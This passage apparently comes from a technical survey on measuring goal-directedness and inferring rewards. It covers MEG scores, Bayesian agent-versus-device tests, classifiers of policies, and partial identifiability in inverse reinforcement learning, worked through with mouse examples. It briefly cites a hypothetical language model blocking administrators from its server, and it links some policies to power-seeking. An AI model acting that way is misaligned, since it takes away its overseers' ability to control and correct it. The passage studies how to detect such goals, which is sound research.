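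Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could guide the choice between frames. MEG alone isn't enough to choose a frame, because the frame that predicts best is always one that includes the agent's own actions. The observer has to choose based on what they need to know. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that might try to block administrators from accessing its server. An operator has an obvious reason to make administrator access the target. If the model scores highly on that target and blocks access more often than it would by chance, the operator should be concerned, even if other targets would give a score of 0.

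On this defence, a system does not have a single degree of goal-directedness. Scores for two systems are comparable only if the variables match, and a low score is evidence only against goals that involve the variables the observer listed. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that the score indicates how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of that system. They say they are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers make the assumptions prominent and keep to suitable settings.

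There is still disagreement about what a MEG score shows. MacDermott and colleagues caution that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness, which implies that an agent can be goal-directed in a way the score does not detect. On Dennett's view, which they adopt, this could only mean that a different set of variables would have made the agent more predictable. But such a set exists for any agent that is not completely random, because the agent's own actions are one. To say that an agent has a hidden goal, and not merely regular habits, the observer must also judge which variables can count as goals, and the definition of MEG includes no criterion for this.

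## Averaging over goals and comparing them with explanations that need no goal

An observer can test whether a system has a goal or merely a habit by asking which of the two predicts its behaviour better. Orseau and colleagues base *Agents and Devices* on this comparison. In their terms, an agent picks actions because they lead towards a goal, while a device follows a direct rule from what it senses to what it does. The observer starts by giving the two equal odds and then applies Bayes' rule:

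P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / (P(record | agent) + P(record | device))

Each probability on the right is a mixture, meaning a weighted average over all the goals, or all the rules, that the observer considers. The observer sets the weights before seeing the record.

### The two mixtures

The agents are ε-greedy, like the error-prone agents in CliffWorld, except that the random move they make with probability ε is never the best one for their goal. The observer doesn't know ε and so averages over all values from 0 to 1. If there are k actions, one of them is best at each step, and the agent takes it b times in T steps, the average is

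P(record | goal) = (1/(k − 1))^(T − b) × 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, b)

C(T, b) is the number of orders in which b best moves and T − b other moves can occur. The factor 1/(T + 1) appears because every count of best moves from 0 to T is equally likely when ε is spread evenly.

Suppose a system with four actions takes the best one on nine of ten steps. The formula gives this record a probability of 1/3 × 1/11 × 1/10, or about 0.003. Random choice gives it (1/4)^10, or about 0.000001, so the record is about 3,200 times more probable under the goal. An observer who knew that ε was 0.1 would give the record a probability of 0.013, so not knowing ε lowers its log-probability by 1.4 nats.

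If there are four possible goals, each has a weight of 1/4. When three of them predict the record badly, the mixture gives the record about a quarter of the 0.003 probability that the fourth goal gives it. Not knowing the goal therefore lowers the record's log-probability by about ln 4, or 1.39 nats, however long the record is.

The devices in the experiments react to what is in the square ahead (six possibilities) and to their own last move (four). The model learns the system's response to each of these 24 situations separately. If the system has responded the same way all n times before, the model gives that response a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4) next time. Ten identical responses to one situation have a joint probability of 1/286, or about 0.0035. A device explanation therefore does well if the system meets few situations and reacts consistently to each.

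### Six trajectories

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld with walls and four coloured balloons. Reaching each balloon was a separate candidate goal. They steered a triangle along six paths and calculated each mixture's loss for each path, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the mixture gives to that path. The mixture with the lower loss explains the path better.

| Path | Device loss (nats) | Agent loss (nats) | Verdict |
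|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

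The path to the blue balloon shows that an agent need not be efficient. It contains many wasted moves, but the balloon is hard to reach, and no simple reactive rule would have led to it.

The wall-following path looks purposeful, and Orseau and colleagues concede that one might say the system "wants to avoid walls". They argue that the path stops looking purposeful once we notice the simple rule that produces it. However, avoiding walls was not one of the four candidate goals, so the experiment doesn't show that the rule explains the path better than that goal does.

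The fifth path is attributed to an agent only if agents can switch goals. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, its loss is 92.1, which is higher than the device's. Orseau and colleagues therefore let agents switch, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. A switch at step 20 adds about 4.4 nats to the loss, including the nats needed to specify the new goal, but on this path allowing switches reduces the total loss by 62. Because each switch adds to the loss, the model can't explain an arbitrary path without penalty by assuming a new goal at every step.

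For the random path, Bayes' rule gives a 92% probability of "device" because the observer has only two categories to choose from and the device mixture has a slightly lower loss than the other. Both mixtures predict the path worse than uniform guessing, which would lose 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats.

### The best goal and the average goal

On a single record, the two approaches calculate different quantities:

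MEG: max over U and β of ln P(record | U, β) − ln P(record | random choice)

Bayesian: ln Σ w_U P(record | U) − ln P(record | device)

Here w_U is the weight of utility function U. Under MEG, adding a utility function to the class can raise the score but never lower it. In the Bayesian calculation, each addition takes weight away from the others, so spreading the weight equally over a million goals can lower the score by up to 13.8 nats.

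Averaging over goals protects the observer from goals that fit by chance. In the earlier example with 100 irrelevant objects, a coin-tossing mouse was likely to look strongly directed at one of them after ten trials. If the observer averages over the objects instead, the mixture's probabilities for all possible records still add up to 1, so the ratio of the mixture's probability to that of random choice averages 1 over the records a coin-tossing mouse produces. The chance that this ratio reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, however many objects there are.

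The approaches also assume different kinds of mistakes. For the mouse that was as careless beside a ledge as anywhere else, MEG was only 0.64 nats, but an ε-greedy forecast with the same utility function would beat guessing by 4.95 nats. The soft-optimal model would be the better choice for an agent that takes more care near the ledge.

Averaging over a large class of goals is harder to compute than maximising over it. Orseau and colleagues solved the decision process once for each of their four goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that their method may scale better, because it can follow gradients through a neural network representing the utility function.

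### A thermostat and a mouse that always goes left

Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions.

An agent's MEG score is the same whether or not a mechanical rule explains its behaviour equally well. A thermostat that always heats when the room is too cold, and never when it is too warm, still scores the maximum of 0.69 nats per reading with respect to keeping the room near its setting.

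For the Bayesian calculation, suppose the candidate goals are to keep the room near the setting, to make it as warm as possible, or to make it as cool as possible. After five cold readings and five warm ones, the agent mixture gives the record a probability of 0.031. The device mixture, which learns a response to each kind of reading, gives 1/6 × 1/6, or 0.028. The probability of "agent" is 52%, which is close to even.

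After 100 readings, though, the probability is 90%. The device model has two error rates to be estimated, one for cold readings and one for warm readings, while the agent model has only one. If the observer instead considered the four possible rules with a single shared error rate, the probability would stay at about 40%. So the result depends on how the observer defines the class of devices, just as a MEG score depends on the target variables.

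The same calculation can distinguish a mouse that always goes left from one that always goes to the cheese. Both mice score the maximum MEG when cheese and side are both target variables. The table gives the probability of "agent" when "get the cheese" and "be on the left" are equally weighted goals and the cheese is on each side half the time.

| Mouse | Devices react to the cheese, 10 trials | Half the device weight on rules that ignore the cheese, 10 trials | The same, 100 trials |
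|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 62% | 76% | 96% |
| Always goes left | 62% | 43% | 49% |

When every device must learn a response to each position of the cheese, the two mice look equally like agents. Once the class includes devices that ignore the cheese, the rule "always go left" is as simple as the goal "be on the left", and more trials can't distinguish them. No rule that ignores the cheese predicts the cheese-seeker's behaviour, so the evidence that it is an agent keeps growing. With the first set of devices, if cheese were the only candidate goal, the odds after ten trials would be 77 to 1 that the left-going mouse is a device.

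### Giving simple goals more weight

Equal weights are impossible if the class of goals is infinite. A common solution is to give a weight of 2^−ℓ to a goal that takes ℓ bits to describe, so that each extra bit lowers the log of the weight by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The Kolmogorov complexity of a description is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) uses weights of this kind for environments in its definition of machine intelligence.

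Such a prior guards against trivial goals that reward an agent for whatever it does. If a mouse follows a patternless list of 1,000 lefts and rights, the goal of following that list predicts every move, which gains 1,000 × ln 2, or 693 nats, over random choice. But describing the list takes 1,000 bits, so the prior subtracts the same 693 nats, leaving no net gain. If "get the cheese" takes 20 bits to describe, that goal also gains 693 nats when a mouse finds cheese on all 1,000 trials, but the prior subtracts only 14.

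The length of a description depends on the language, however. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) points out that one could choose a language in which a favoured explanation is the single symbol 0 and all others are extremely long. (It also proves that simplicity can't identify the goal if the agent's way of planning is unknown too.) Switching between two general-purpose languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. If one goal predicts a long record much better than another, the evidence will eventually outweigh that amount. But if both predict the record equally well, the choice of language can decide the result.

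The comparison between agents and devices has this weakness too. Solomonoff's prior gives every computable device a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. One of these devices combines a planning program with a description of a goal and behaves exactly like an agent with that goal. If the planning program takes c bits, describing an agent as a device takes at most about c extra bits. The odds in favour of "agent" therefore can't exceed about 2^c to 1, however long the record of behaviour is. The agent explanation has an advantage only because the observer doesn't count the planner's bits when describing an agent.

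Using a speed prior, which penalises slow programs, changes this. AlphaGo's policy network plays strong Go without searching ahead. Describing it as a mechanism takes a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but describing the goal of winning at Go takes little space. A program that found the best move by exhaustive search would also be short, but it would be hopelessly slow, so under a speed prior it is no longer a low-penalty alternative to the goal. Orseau and colleagues warn that almost everything may then look like an agent, because the time agents spend planning is still not penalised. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on goals, to 2^−2ℓ, but give no reason for that factor. None of their experiments used a universal prior or a speed prior.

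### Policies that suit many reward functions

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, average over goals as Orseau and colleagues do, but compare the result with random choice, as in MEG. They ask how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimising a random reward function than from picking a policy at random:

G(π) = P(π | optimal for a random reward function) / P(π | random policy)

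Suppose a mouse lives in two rooms, can stay or cross at each step, and gets a random reward for each step it spends in a room. There are four deterministic policies. Half of all reward functions favour the left room, which makes "stay on the left, cross from the right" optimal, and the other half favour the right room, which makes the reverse policy optimal. Each of these two policies has probability 1/2 under random rewards and 1/4 under random policies, so G = 2. The other two policies, always staying and always crossing, are optimal only if the rooms are exactly equal, which has probability 0, so G = 0.

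In larger environments nobody can count the reward functions, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies in the two ways and train a classifier to predict which way produced each policy. If the classifier assigns a policy probability p of having come from a reward function, then G = p/(1 − p). In the two-room example, p is 2/3.

They also use sparse reward functions, which give almost no reward outside a few transitions, as a substitute for simple ones. They describe a definition by Vanessa Kosoy that measures simplicity directly, using Kolmogorov complexity. Under this definition, a policy is agentic if there is a simple utility function for which any policy that does as well must be far more complex than the function. A trivial goal fails this test because it is about as complex as the policy it copies. But computing a score from Kosoy's definition requires searching all utility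 functions, whereas counting rewarded transitions is easy.

Xu and Rivera first tested their method on 10,000 random decision processes, each with ten states, four actions and the option of staying put in any state. The most useful feature for the classifiers was whether a policy stayed put, which policies derived from rewards did less often. Those policies also passed through states with more exits. Xu and Rivera link both tendencies to power-seeking, since they keep more options open. When they removed structure from the environments, optimal policies became almost evenly spread over all possible policies, which left little for a classifier to detect. They also failed to build a good classifier to distinguish sparse from dense rewards.

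The results were less clear in Taxi, a standard task with 500 states in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger. The classifiers learned to separate policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense rewards. Xu and Rivera then changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the cab got stuck in loops, but the ratings hardly moved. They also swapped every action for another in a way that preserved where the cab stood still, and the ratings stayed the same. They concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays in place.

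Ordinary Taxi agents got ratings typical of dense rewards, no matter how long they were trained. In an earlier forum post on the project, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, a slightly different definition of sparse gave the opposite result for agents trained for up to about 10,000 episodes. Xu and Rivera call the Taxi tests inconclusive, which seems right.

Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on mathematics problems, computing the loss from one random token, ten, or all of the tokens in each text. A classifier using the model's internal activations ranked the three cases in the right order, even on a dataset it had not been trained on. This shows that sparse training leaves a detectable trace, but the trace may not be a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard add that different systems can implement the same goal in radically different ways, which is a problem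 for any classifier that relies on internal states. Xu and Rivera tested only one model, and acknowledge that their classifier may not work on others.

### A goal for every deterministic system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, question whether any test of behaviour could separate agents from devices. They describe a system only by how its outputs depend on its inputs. They then imagine an environment with a success signal and attribute that environment to the system as its beliefs and goal. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of succeeding at least once in it.

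Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because the attribution can be one in which success does not depend on behaviour. A stricter condition is that the system's behaviour be the only optimal one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper by the same researchers, proves that all deterministic systems, and no others, meet this condition. For any deterministic rule, one can imagine an environment in which the first departure from the rule makes success impossible. A system that randomises is a mixture of deterministic systems, and if the mixture is optimal, they do equally well, so it is never the only optimum.

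McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of no-go theorem and present it as a challenge for Orseau and colleagues. Like Shah's argument, it shows that the existence of a fitting goal isn't by itself evidence of agency. The Bayesian test doesn't rely on existence, though. It gives little weight to an environment invented to match one rule, because the environment takes as long to describe as the rule. The theorem does establish that only the weights can separate agents from devices. McGregor and colleagues don't propose any weights. They acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another, and suspect that the way to do so lies in the limits on what real agents can compute or remember.

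Such limits can reverse the result about randomness. Suppose a driver must take the second of two exits but can't tell them apart or remember passing one. Making the same choice every time fails, because the driver either takes the first exit or misses both. The best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. The driver's goal explains this behaviour completely, yet its MEG score is 0 because the forecast based on that goal is the same as random guessing.

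In this framework the imagined environment doesn't have to match the real one, so the observer must infer beliefs along with goals. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) describes related work that reads beliefs from a system's internal state and requires them to follow Bayes' theorem as new input arrives. McGregor and colleagues, who look only at behaviour, find a variation on this rule. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once and has a 90% chance of succeeding at its first step, but can't sense whether it did. If it succeeded, action A would bring a second success, but if it failed, only action B can bring a first one. The agent should choose B, so it behaves as if it were certain of having failed.

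Letting beliefs vary gives the observer many more possible explanations. The mouse that always goes left may want to be on the left, or it may want cheese and believe that the cheese is always there.

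## Which utility functions the same behaviour cannot tell apart

An observer may be unable to work out what a mouse wants even if they know what it believes, how it plans (including its β), and, from watching it long enough, the probability of every action in every state. This is because several reward functions can produce exactly the same policy. When they do, the reward is only partially identifiable, which means that unlimited data would narrow it down to a set of functions but not to a single one.

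Ng and Russell pointed out the extreme case in 2000: if the reward is the same everywhere, every policy is optimal, because none does better than any other. They also showed that a reward makes a given policy optimal exactly when, in every state, the policy's action brings at least as much discounted reward as switching to another action for one step. In a known environment, this condition is a set of linear inequalities, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them.

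### Ambiguity that an experiment can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish representational ambiguity, which remains however many experiments the observer runs, from ambiguity that experiments can remove. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for reaching four states produce the same optimal behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents, and remove the ambiguity by rescaling every reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. They also class constant rewards as representational ambiguity. Every behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, including the behaviour of an agent with a real goal, so no experiment can rule out a constant reward.

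Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. An experimenter can remove this ambiguity by observing the agent in other environments, as a psychologist might rearrange a mouse's maze. Amin and Singh prove that a small number of environments is enough if the experimenter can freely choose how actions lead from state to state.

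Their agents are perfectly optimal. If the agent is instead soft-optimal with a known β, less of the ambiguity is representational. A constant reward would make the agent move at random, so the observer can rule it out as soon as the agent favours some action. The behaviour also determines the scale of the reward, which it wouldn't if β were unknown. Adding the same amount to every reward still makes no difference, unless the agent can affect how long the episode lasts. In that case, an extra +1 per step gives it a reason to take longer.

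### Three rewards for one policy

Very different reward functions can still produce the same behaviour in a soft-optimal agent. Suppose a mouse in its nest can stay there, which ends the episode, or enter a tunnel. From the tunnel it can turn back or go on to a larder, which contains cheese 75% of the time. Either choice ends the episode. The table gives three possible reward functions.

| What happens | Cheese reward | Tunnel reward | Empty-larder reward |
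|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the nest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enters the tunnel | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Turns back | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Finds cheese in the larder | +4 | +1 | +2 |
| Finds the larder empty | 0 | −3 | +6 |

With the cheese reward, the mouse dislikes the effort of entering the tunnel but likes cheese. With the tunnel reward, it enjoys entering the tunnel and hates turning back. With the empty-larder reward, it would rather find no cheese. Yet at β = 1 all three mice enter the tunnel 89% of the time and, once inside, go on to the larder 95% of the time.

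Under the cheese reward, going on is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 on average and turning back is worth 0, so the mouse goes on with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or 0.95. The soft value of the tunnel is ln(e³ + 1) = 3.05. Entering is therefore worth −1 + 3.05 = 2.05 and staying is worth 0, so the mouse enters with probability 0.89. Under the tunnel reward, going on is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 on average and turning back is worth −3, so the difference is still 3. The soft value of the tunnel falls to 0.05, but entering now brings +2, so entering is again worth 2.05 in total.

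The tunnel reward is the cheese reward after potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Here the discount factor γ is 1, and Φ is 3 in the tunnel and 0 everywhere else. The mouse gains 3 when it enters the tunnel and loses 3 when it leaves, so the total for each complete trip is unchanged. In general, if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, shaping changes the total by −Φ(starting state), which the agent can't influence.

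Redistributing the cheese reward over successor states gives the empty-larder reward. This changes the rewards for the different states an action may lead to, but keeps the action's expected reward the same. The expected reward for going on is still 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved that two reward functions have the same soft-optimal policy, at a given β and in a given environment, exactly when potential shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. The theorem also covers agents that apply the Boltzmann formula to ordinary Q-values, which assume optimal behaviour in later steps.

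Cao and colleagues had earlier found a formula for the whole set, for rewards that depend only on the state and action:

r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The observer can choose any function v, and it becomes the soft value function of the resulting reward. A policy has one fewer independent number per state than a reward function, and v(s) is the missing number.

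Setting v to zero and β to 1 gives r = ln π. The mouse's rewards are then −0.12 for entering, −2.17 for staying, −0.05 for going on and −3.05 for turning back. On average, these rewards are also a shaped version of the cheese reward, with the soft values as the potential. So even if the mouse wants cheese, watching it in this environment can't rule out that it only values acting as it does.

### Why noisy behaviour reveals more

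If β were infinite, the mouse would always enter the tunnel and always go on. The observer would learn that the mouse prefers reaching the larder to turning back or staying in the nest, but not how strongly. Entering the tunnel and turning back might be almost as good for the mouse as reaching the larder, or far worse than staying in the nest.

The mouse at β = 1 goes on 20 times as often as it turns back, and since ln 20 is about 3, going on must be worth 3 more. It enters 7.8 times as often as it stays, so entering is worth 2.05 more than staying, counting the soft value of the tunnel. Compared with staying, then, a trip to the larder is worth +2 on average and a wasted trip −1. All three rewards in the table give both of these values. The observer can derive equations from this behaviour because the mouse makes mistakes; perfect behaviour would give only inequalities.

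*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a soft-optimal policy determines how every possible policy ranks by expected reward in the same environment. An optimal policy determines this ranking only in special cases, such as when there is only one state with two actions.

Skalse and colleagues describe the larger set of rewards that fit an optimal agent. A reward belongs to the set if each state can be given a value that equals the reward plus the discounted value of the next state for every optimal action, and exceeds that sum by any amount for every other action. This description assumes that the agent takes each of its optimal actions some of the time. Without that assumption, the observer can't conclude that the actions the agent never takes are worse, so the zero reward is possible again.

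The extra information from noisy behaviour may take a long time to collect. If β were 3, the mouse would turn back about once in 8,100 visits to the tunnel, so an observer who saw a few hundred visits would learn little more than from a mouse that made no mistakes. The calculation also requires the mistakes to follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, which real mistakes may not do.

Skalse and colleagues found the same pattern when people compare pairs of behaviours. If someone never errs, we learn only which behaviour they think is better. If they err more often when the two are close in value, we can also learn how much better it is. Comparisons can even distinguish utility functions that actions can't. If we could ask the mouse to compare entering the tunnel with doing nothing, ignoring whatever comes next, we could tell from its answers whether entering is worth −1 or +2.

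### What goes wrong when the environment changes

This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who wants a robot to do well at the same task in the same environment, because the trip to the larder is the best choice under all three rewards.

But suppose the larder is now always empty. A trip there is worth −1 under both the cheese and tunnel rewards, so staying in the nest is better. Under the empty-larder reward the trip is worth +5, so going is better. At β = 1, a mouse with the cheese reward would now enter the tunnel 42% of the time, and one with the empty-larder reward 99% of the time. The ambiguity between the cheese and empty-larder rewards is therefore experimental, and emptying the larder would remove it.

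Much smaller changes can have the same effect. A reward of +18 for cheese and −42 for an empty larder also averages 3 when there is cheese 75% of the time. If that falls to 70%, the average drops to 0 and a mouse with this reward should stay in the nest, although the trip is still worth +1.8 to a mouse with the cheese reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, however slightly, redistribution can give that action any average reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if the probabilities change in even one state, two rewards that fit the original behaviour can be as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows.

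These are worst cases, and they depend on extreme rewards. An observer who could assume that all rewards lie between −10 and +10 would know that changing the chance of cheese by five percentage points shifts the average value of going on by at most 1. The theorems rule out a guarantee for observers who assume no such limit on rewards.

The cheese and tunnel rewards can lead to different behaviour when the discount factor changes. Suppose a robot given either reward counts the next step a quarter as much as the present one. With the cheese reward, the trip is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so the robot stays in the nest. With the tunnel reward, the trip is worth +2, so the robot goes. Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any change in the discount factor, rewards that explain the same behaviour are not guaranteed to produce the same behaviour after the change, unless actions have no effect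 on what happens next.

### Fixing one reward in every state

Economists face this problem when they predict how people would respond to policies that no government has tried. Denmark, for instance, has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and used those preferences to predict the effects of lower rates. The accuracy of such a prediction depends on how accurately the preferences were inferred.

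The economists Magnac and Thesmar published their version of the identification theorem in 2002, almost two decades before Cao and colleagues stated it for reinforcement learning. As Kang restates it, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by a potential that depends on the state. Magnac and Thesmar also gave the standard remedy of treating the reward for one "anchor" action in each state as known. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the model specifies the cost of a new engine.

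Suppose the observer knows that staying in the nest and turning back are both worth 0 to the mouse. The mouse turns back 4.7% of the time, so the soft value of the tunnel must be −ln 0.047, or about 3.05. Going on must then be worth 3 on average, and entering must be worth −1. The observer has recovered at least the averages of the cheese reward.

If the observer had assumed that turning back was worth −3, the same steps would have led to the tunnel reward. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is true for behaviour in the original environment. But if the assumed value is wrong, predictions for a new environment can be wrong, so the anchor should be an action whose reward the observer has an independent way of knowing.

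### Watching the agent in several environments

Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough to identify the reward, up to an added constant, without any anchor. The environments may differ in where actions lead or in the discount factor. Each environment alone leaves one free value per state, but the reward is the same in both, so the formula must give the same answer in both for every state and action. With S states and k actions, this gives S × k equations for 2S unknown values.

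The condition that Cao and colleagues gave for success is hard to check in practice. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With S states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2S − 1 of the equations are independent. They found the required 35 independent equations in all 100 of their randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions. They also recovered the reward in a grid of 100 squares, either from two agents whose moves went astray at different rates or from two agents with different discount factors.

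When the probabilities are estimated from data, small errors can make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore also derive a safety margin that the estimated equations must meet.

All these results assume that reward depends only on the state and action. That assumption excludes redistribution over successor states and lets an observer detect potential shaping. Suppose a stone blocks the tunnel half the time, and a mouse that finds it blocked goes home. If the mouse gets its reward for setting out, whether or not it reaches the tunnel, it will set out 63% of the time with the cheese reward and 88% of the time with the tunnel reward, so the observer can easily tell the two rewards apart.

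But suppose the +2 in the tunnel reward is for arriving in the tunnel, and a mouse that finds it blocked gets −1. Both mice then set out 63% of the time. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor, and calculations by Skalse and colleagues extend this to soft-optimal policies. If reward can depend on where an action leads, an observer cannot tell the cheese reward from the tunnel reward by rearranging the maze, and would need mice with a different discount factor.

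Rolland and colleagues also found that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward, even one that depends only on the state and action, when part of the state changes independently of the agent and everything else in the environment, as the weather or a stock price might. For example, a mouse that loves sunny days will behave the same as one that doesn't, because neither can affect the weather.

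The observer may not need the exact reward, though. Rolland and colleagues derive a second test of whether every reward that fits the observed agents also gives an optimal policy in a particular new environment. In a grid of 400 states with random wind, they couldn't identify the reward from any number of agents. But after they had observed four agents under different wind patterns, further agents added no information, and the recovered reward produced optimal behaviour under a new pattern. In a model of a company deciding how much to invest, two environments supplied only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to identify the reward, but this was enough to predict the company's behaviour when economic shocks were much larger.

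They could identify the company's reward exactly because they assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, which left only three weights to find. If the company cared about something else, such as its reputation, they could not have discovered it this way.

Utility functions are even harder to tell apart when the agent does not discount exponentially. Many psychologists and economists think that people discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away counts 1/(1 + t) as much as an immediate one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that is 30. Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 +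 30/3 = +1, so they buy the membership. Once they are members, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that observing these agents does not, in general, reveal enough about their reward to determine the optimal policy. With exponential discounting, the remaining ambiguity about the reward matters only if the environment or the discount factor changes. For these agents, it can leave the optimal policy unknown even if neither changes and the observer knows exactly how the agent discounts.

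### Consequences for known-utility and unknown-utility scores

In the original environment, each policy has the same expected utility under the cheese, tunnel and empty-larder rewards. The three rewards therefore have the same maximum entropy policy set, and any mouse, soft-optimal or not, has the same known-utility MEG with respect to each of them. A high score for the cheese reward means that the mouse does well by that reward and by every other reward in the indistinguishable set, so it can't show that the cheese reward is the mouse's own. If a developer names the training reward as the goal, a system can get a perfect score and still value something else, which it would act on in a different environment.

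If the agent is optimal, its score is the same across an even larger set of utility functions, because any two with the same optimal policies give it the same MEG. We can tell some of these functions apart if the agent makes mistakes. If the mouse on the path with ten forks never takes a wrong turn, its score is the same whether the penalty at the ledge is 100 or 1, but once it makes mistakes, the two scores differ widely. But mistakes never help to tell apart rewards that differ only by potential shaping or redistribution.

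In an unknown-utility search, one run could return the cheese reward and another, from a different starting point, could return the tunnel reward with an identical score. An observer who runs the search many times should therefore compare the fitted functions as well as their scores.

Restricting the class of utility functions removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose the class contains only functions that assign a reward to each place the mouse reaches, as in CliffWorld. The tunnel reward is then excluded, because it gives the mouse 0 for staying at home but −3 for returning there. The empty-larder reward remains a candidate, since it differs from the cheese reward only in the rewards it assigns to two places.

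Kang gives the exact condition under which such a restriction works. Rewards that depend only on the state are identifiable up to a constant if every non-constant potential, when used for shaping, would make the reward depend on the action. The larder example does not meet this condition, because finding cheese and finding nothing can have different potentials that average out to the potential of being at home. The condition is easier to meet in a deterministic maze if its paths overlap enough. Kang shows that adversarial IRL, a popular method that tries to learn the reward and the potential separately, is guaranteed to recover the reward only under assumptions of this kind.

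If the mouse hates turning back, a search limited to rewards that depend only on place will return the wrong reward. It will return the cheese reward or the empty-larder reward, with the highest possible score for a soft-optimal agent, and the score will not show that the search excluded the mouse's actual reward.

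## Inferring goals when the agent's way of planning is also unknown

So far the observer has known everything except β about how the agent turns a reward function into behaviour. But a mouse may be short-sighted, forgetful or mistaken about where the cheese is. The observer then has to use a single record of behaviour to infer both what the mouse wants and how it tries to get it.

### Every reward function fits every policy

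In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann represent an agent as a planner p and a reward function R. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the policy exactly, so further observation can't help.

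For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π, because one possible planner outputs π for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even the exact opposite of the true one.

Suppose the mouse that always goes left wants cheese but wrongly believes the cheese is always on the left. The table gives five pairs that fit its behaviour.

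| Planner | Reward function | What the mouse would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the cheese is on the left and takes the action it expects to be best | +1 for cheese, −1 for none | Wants cheese but is wrong about where it is |
| Goes left whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | +1 for going left, 0 for going right | Wants to go left |
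| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going left, 0 for going right | Hates going left and does what it hates |
| Believes the cheese is on the left and takes the action it expects to be worst | −1 for cheese, +1 for none | Hates cheese and tries to get it |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. One has an indifferent planner and no reward, one has a greedy planner and a reward for doing whatever the agent does, and one reverses the signs of both the greedy planner and its reward. The bottom row reverses both signs in the top row. The ambiguity between U at rationality β and −U at rationality −β is a special case of this reversal, which works for any planner.

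All five pairs predict the same move on every trial, but someone who wanted to help the mouse would act differently under each. They might show it where the cheese is, leave it alone or take the cheese away. The potential harm can be measured by regret, the difference between the highest achievable utility and the utility a policy achieves. For any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. For example, a helper who always brings cheese has a regret of 2 if the mouse hates it, because the utility is −1 when it could have been +1. A helper who tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whether the mouse likes or hates cheese, and no policy can guarantee less.

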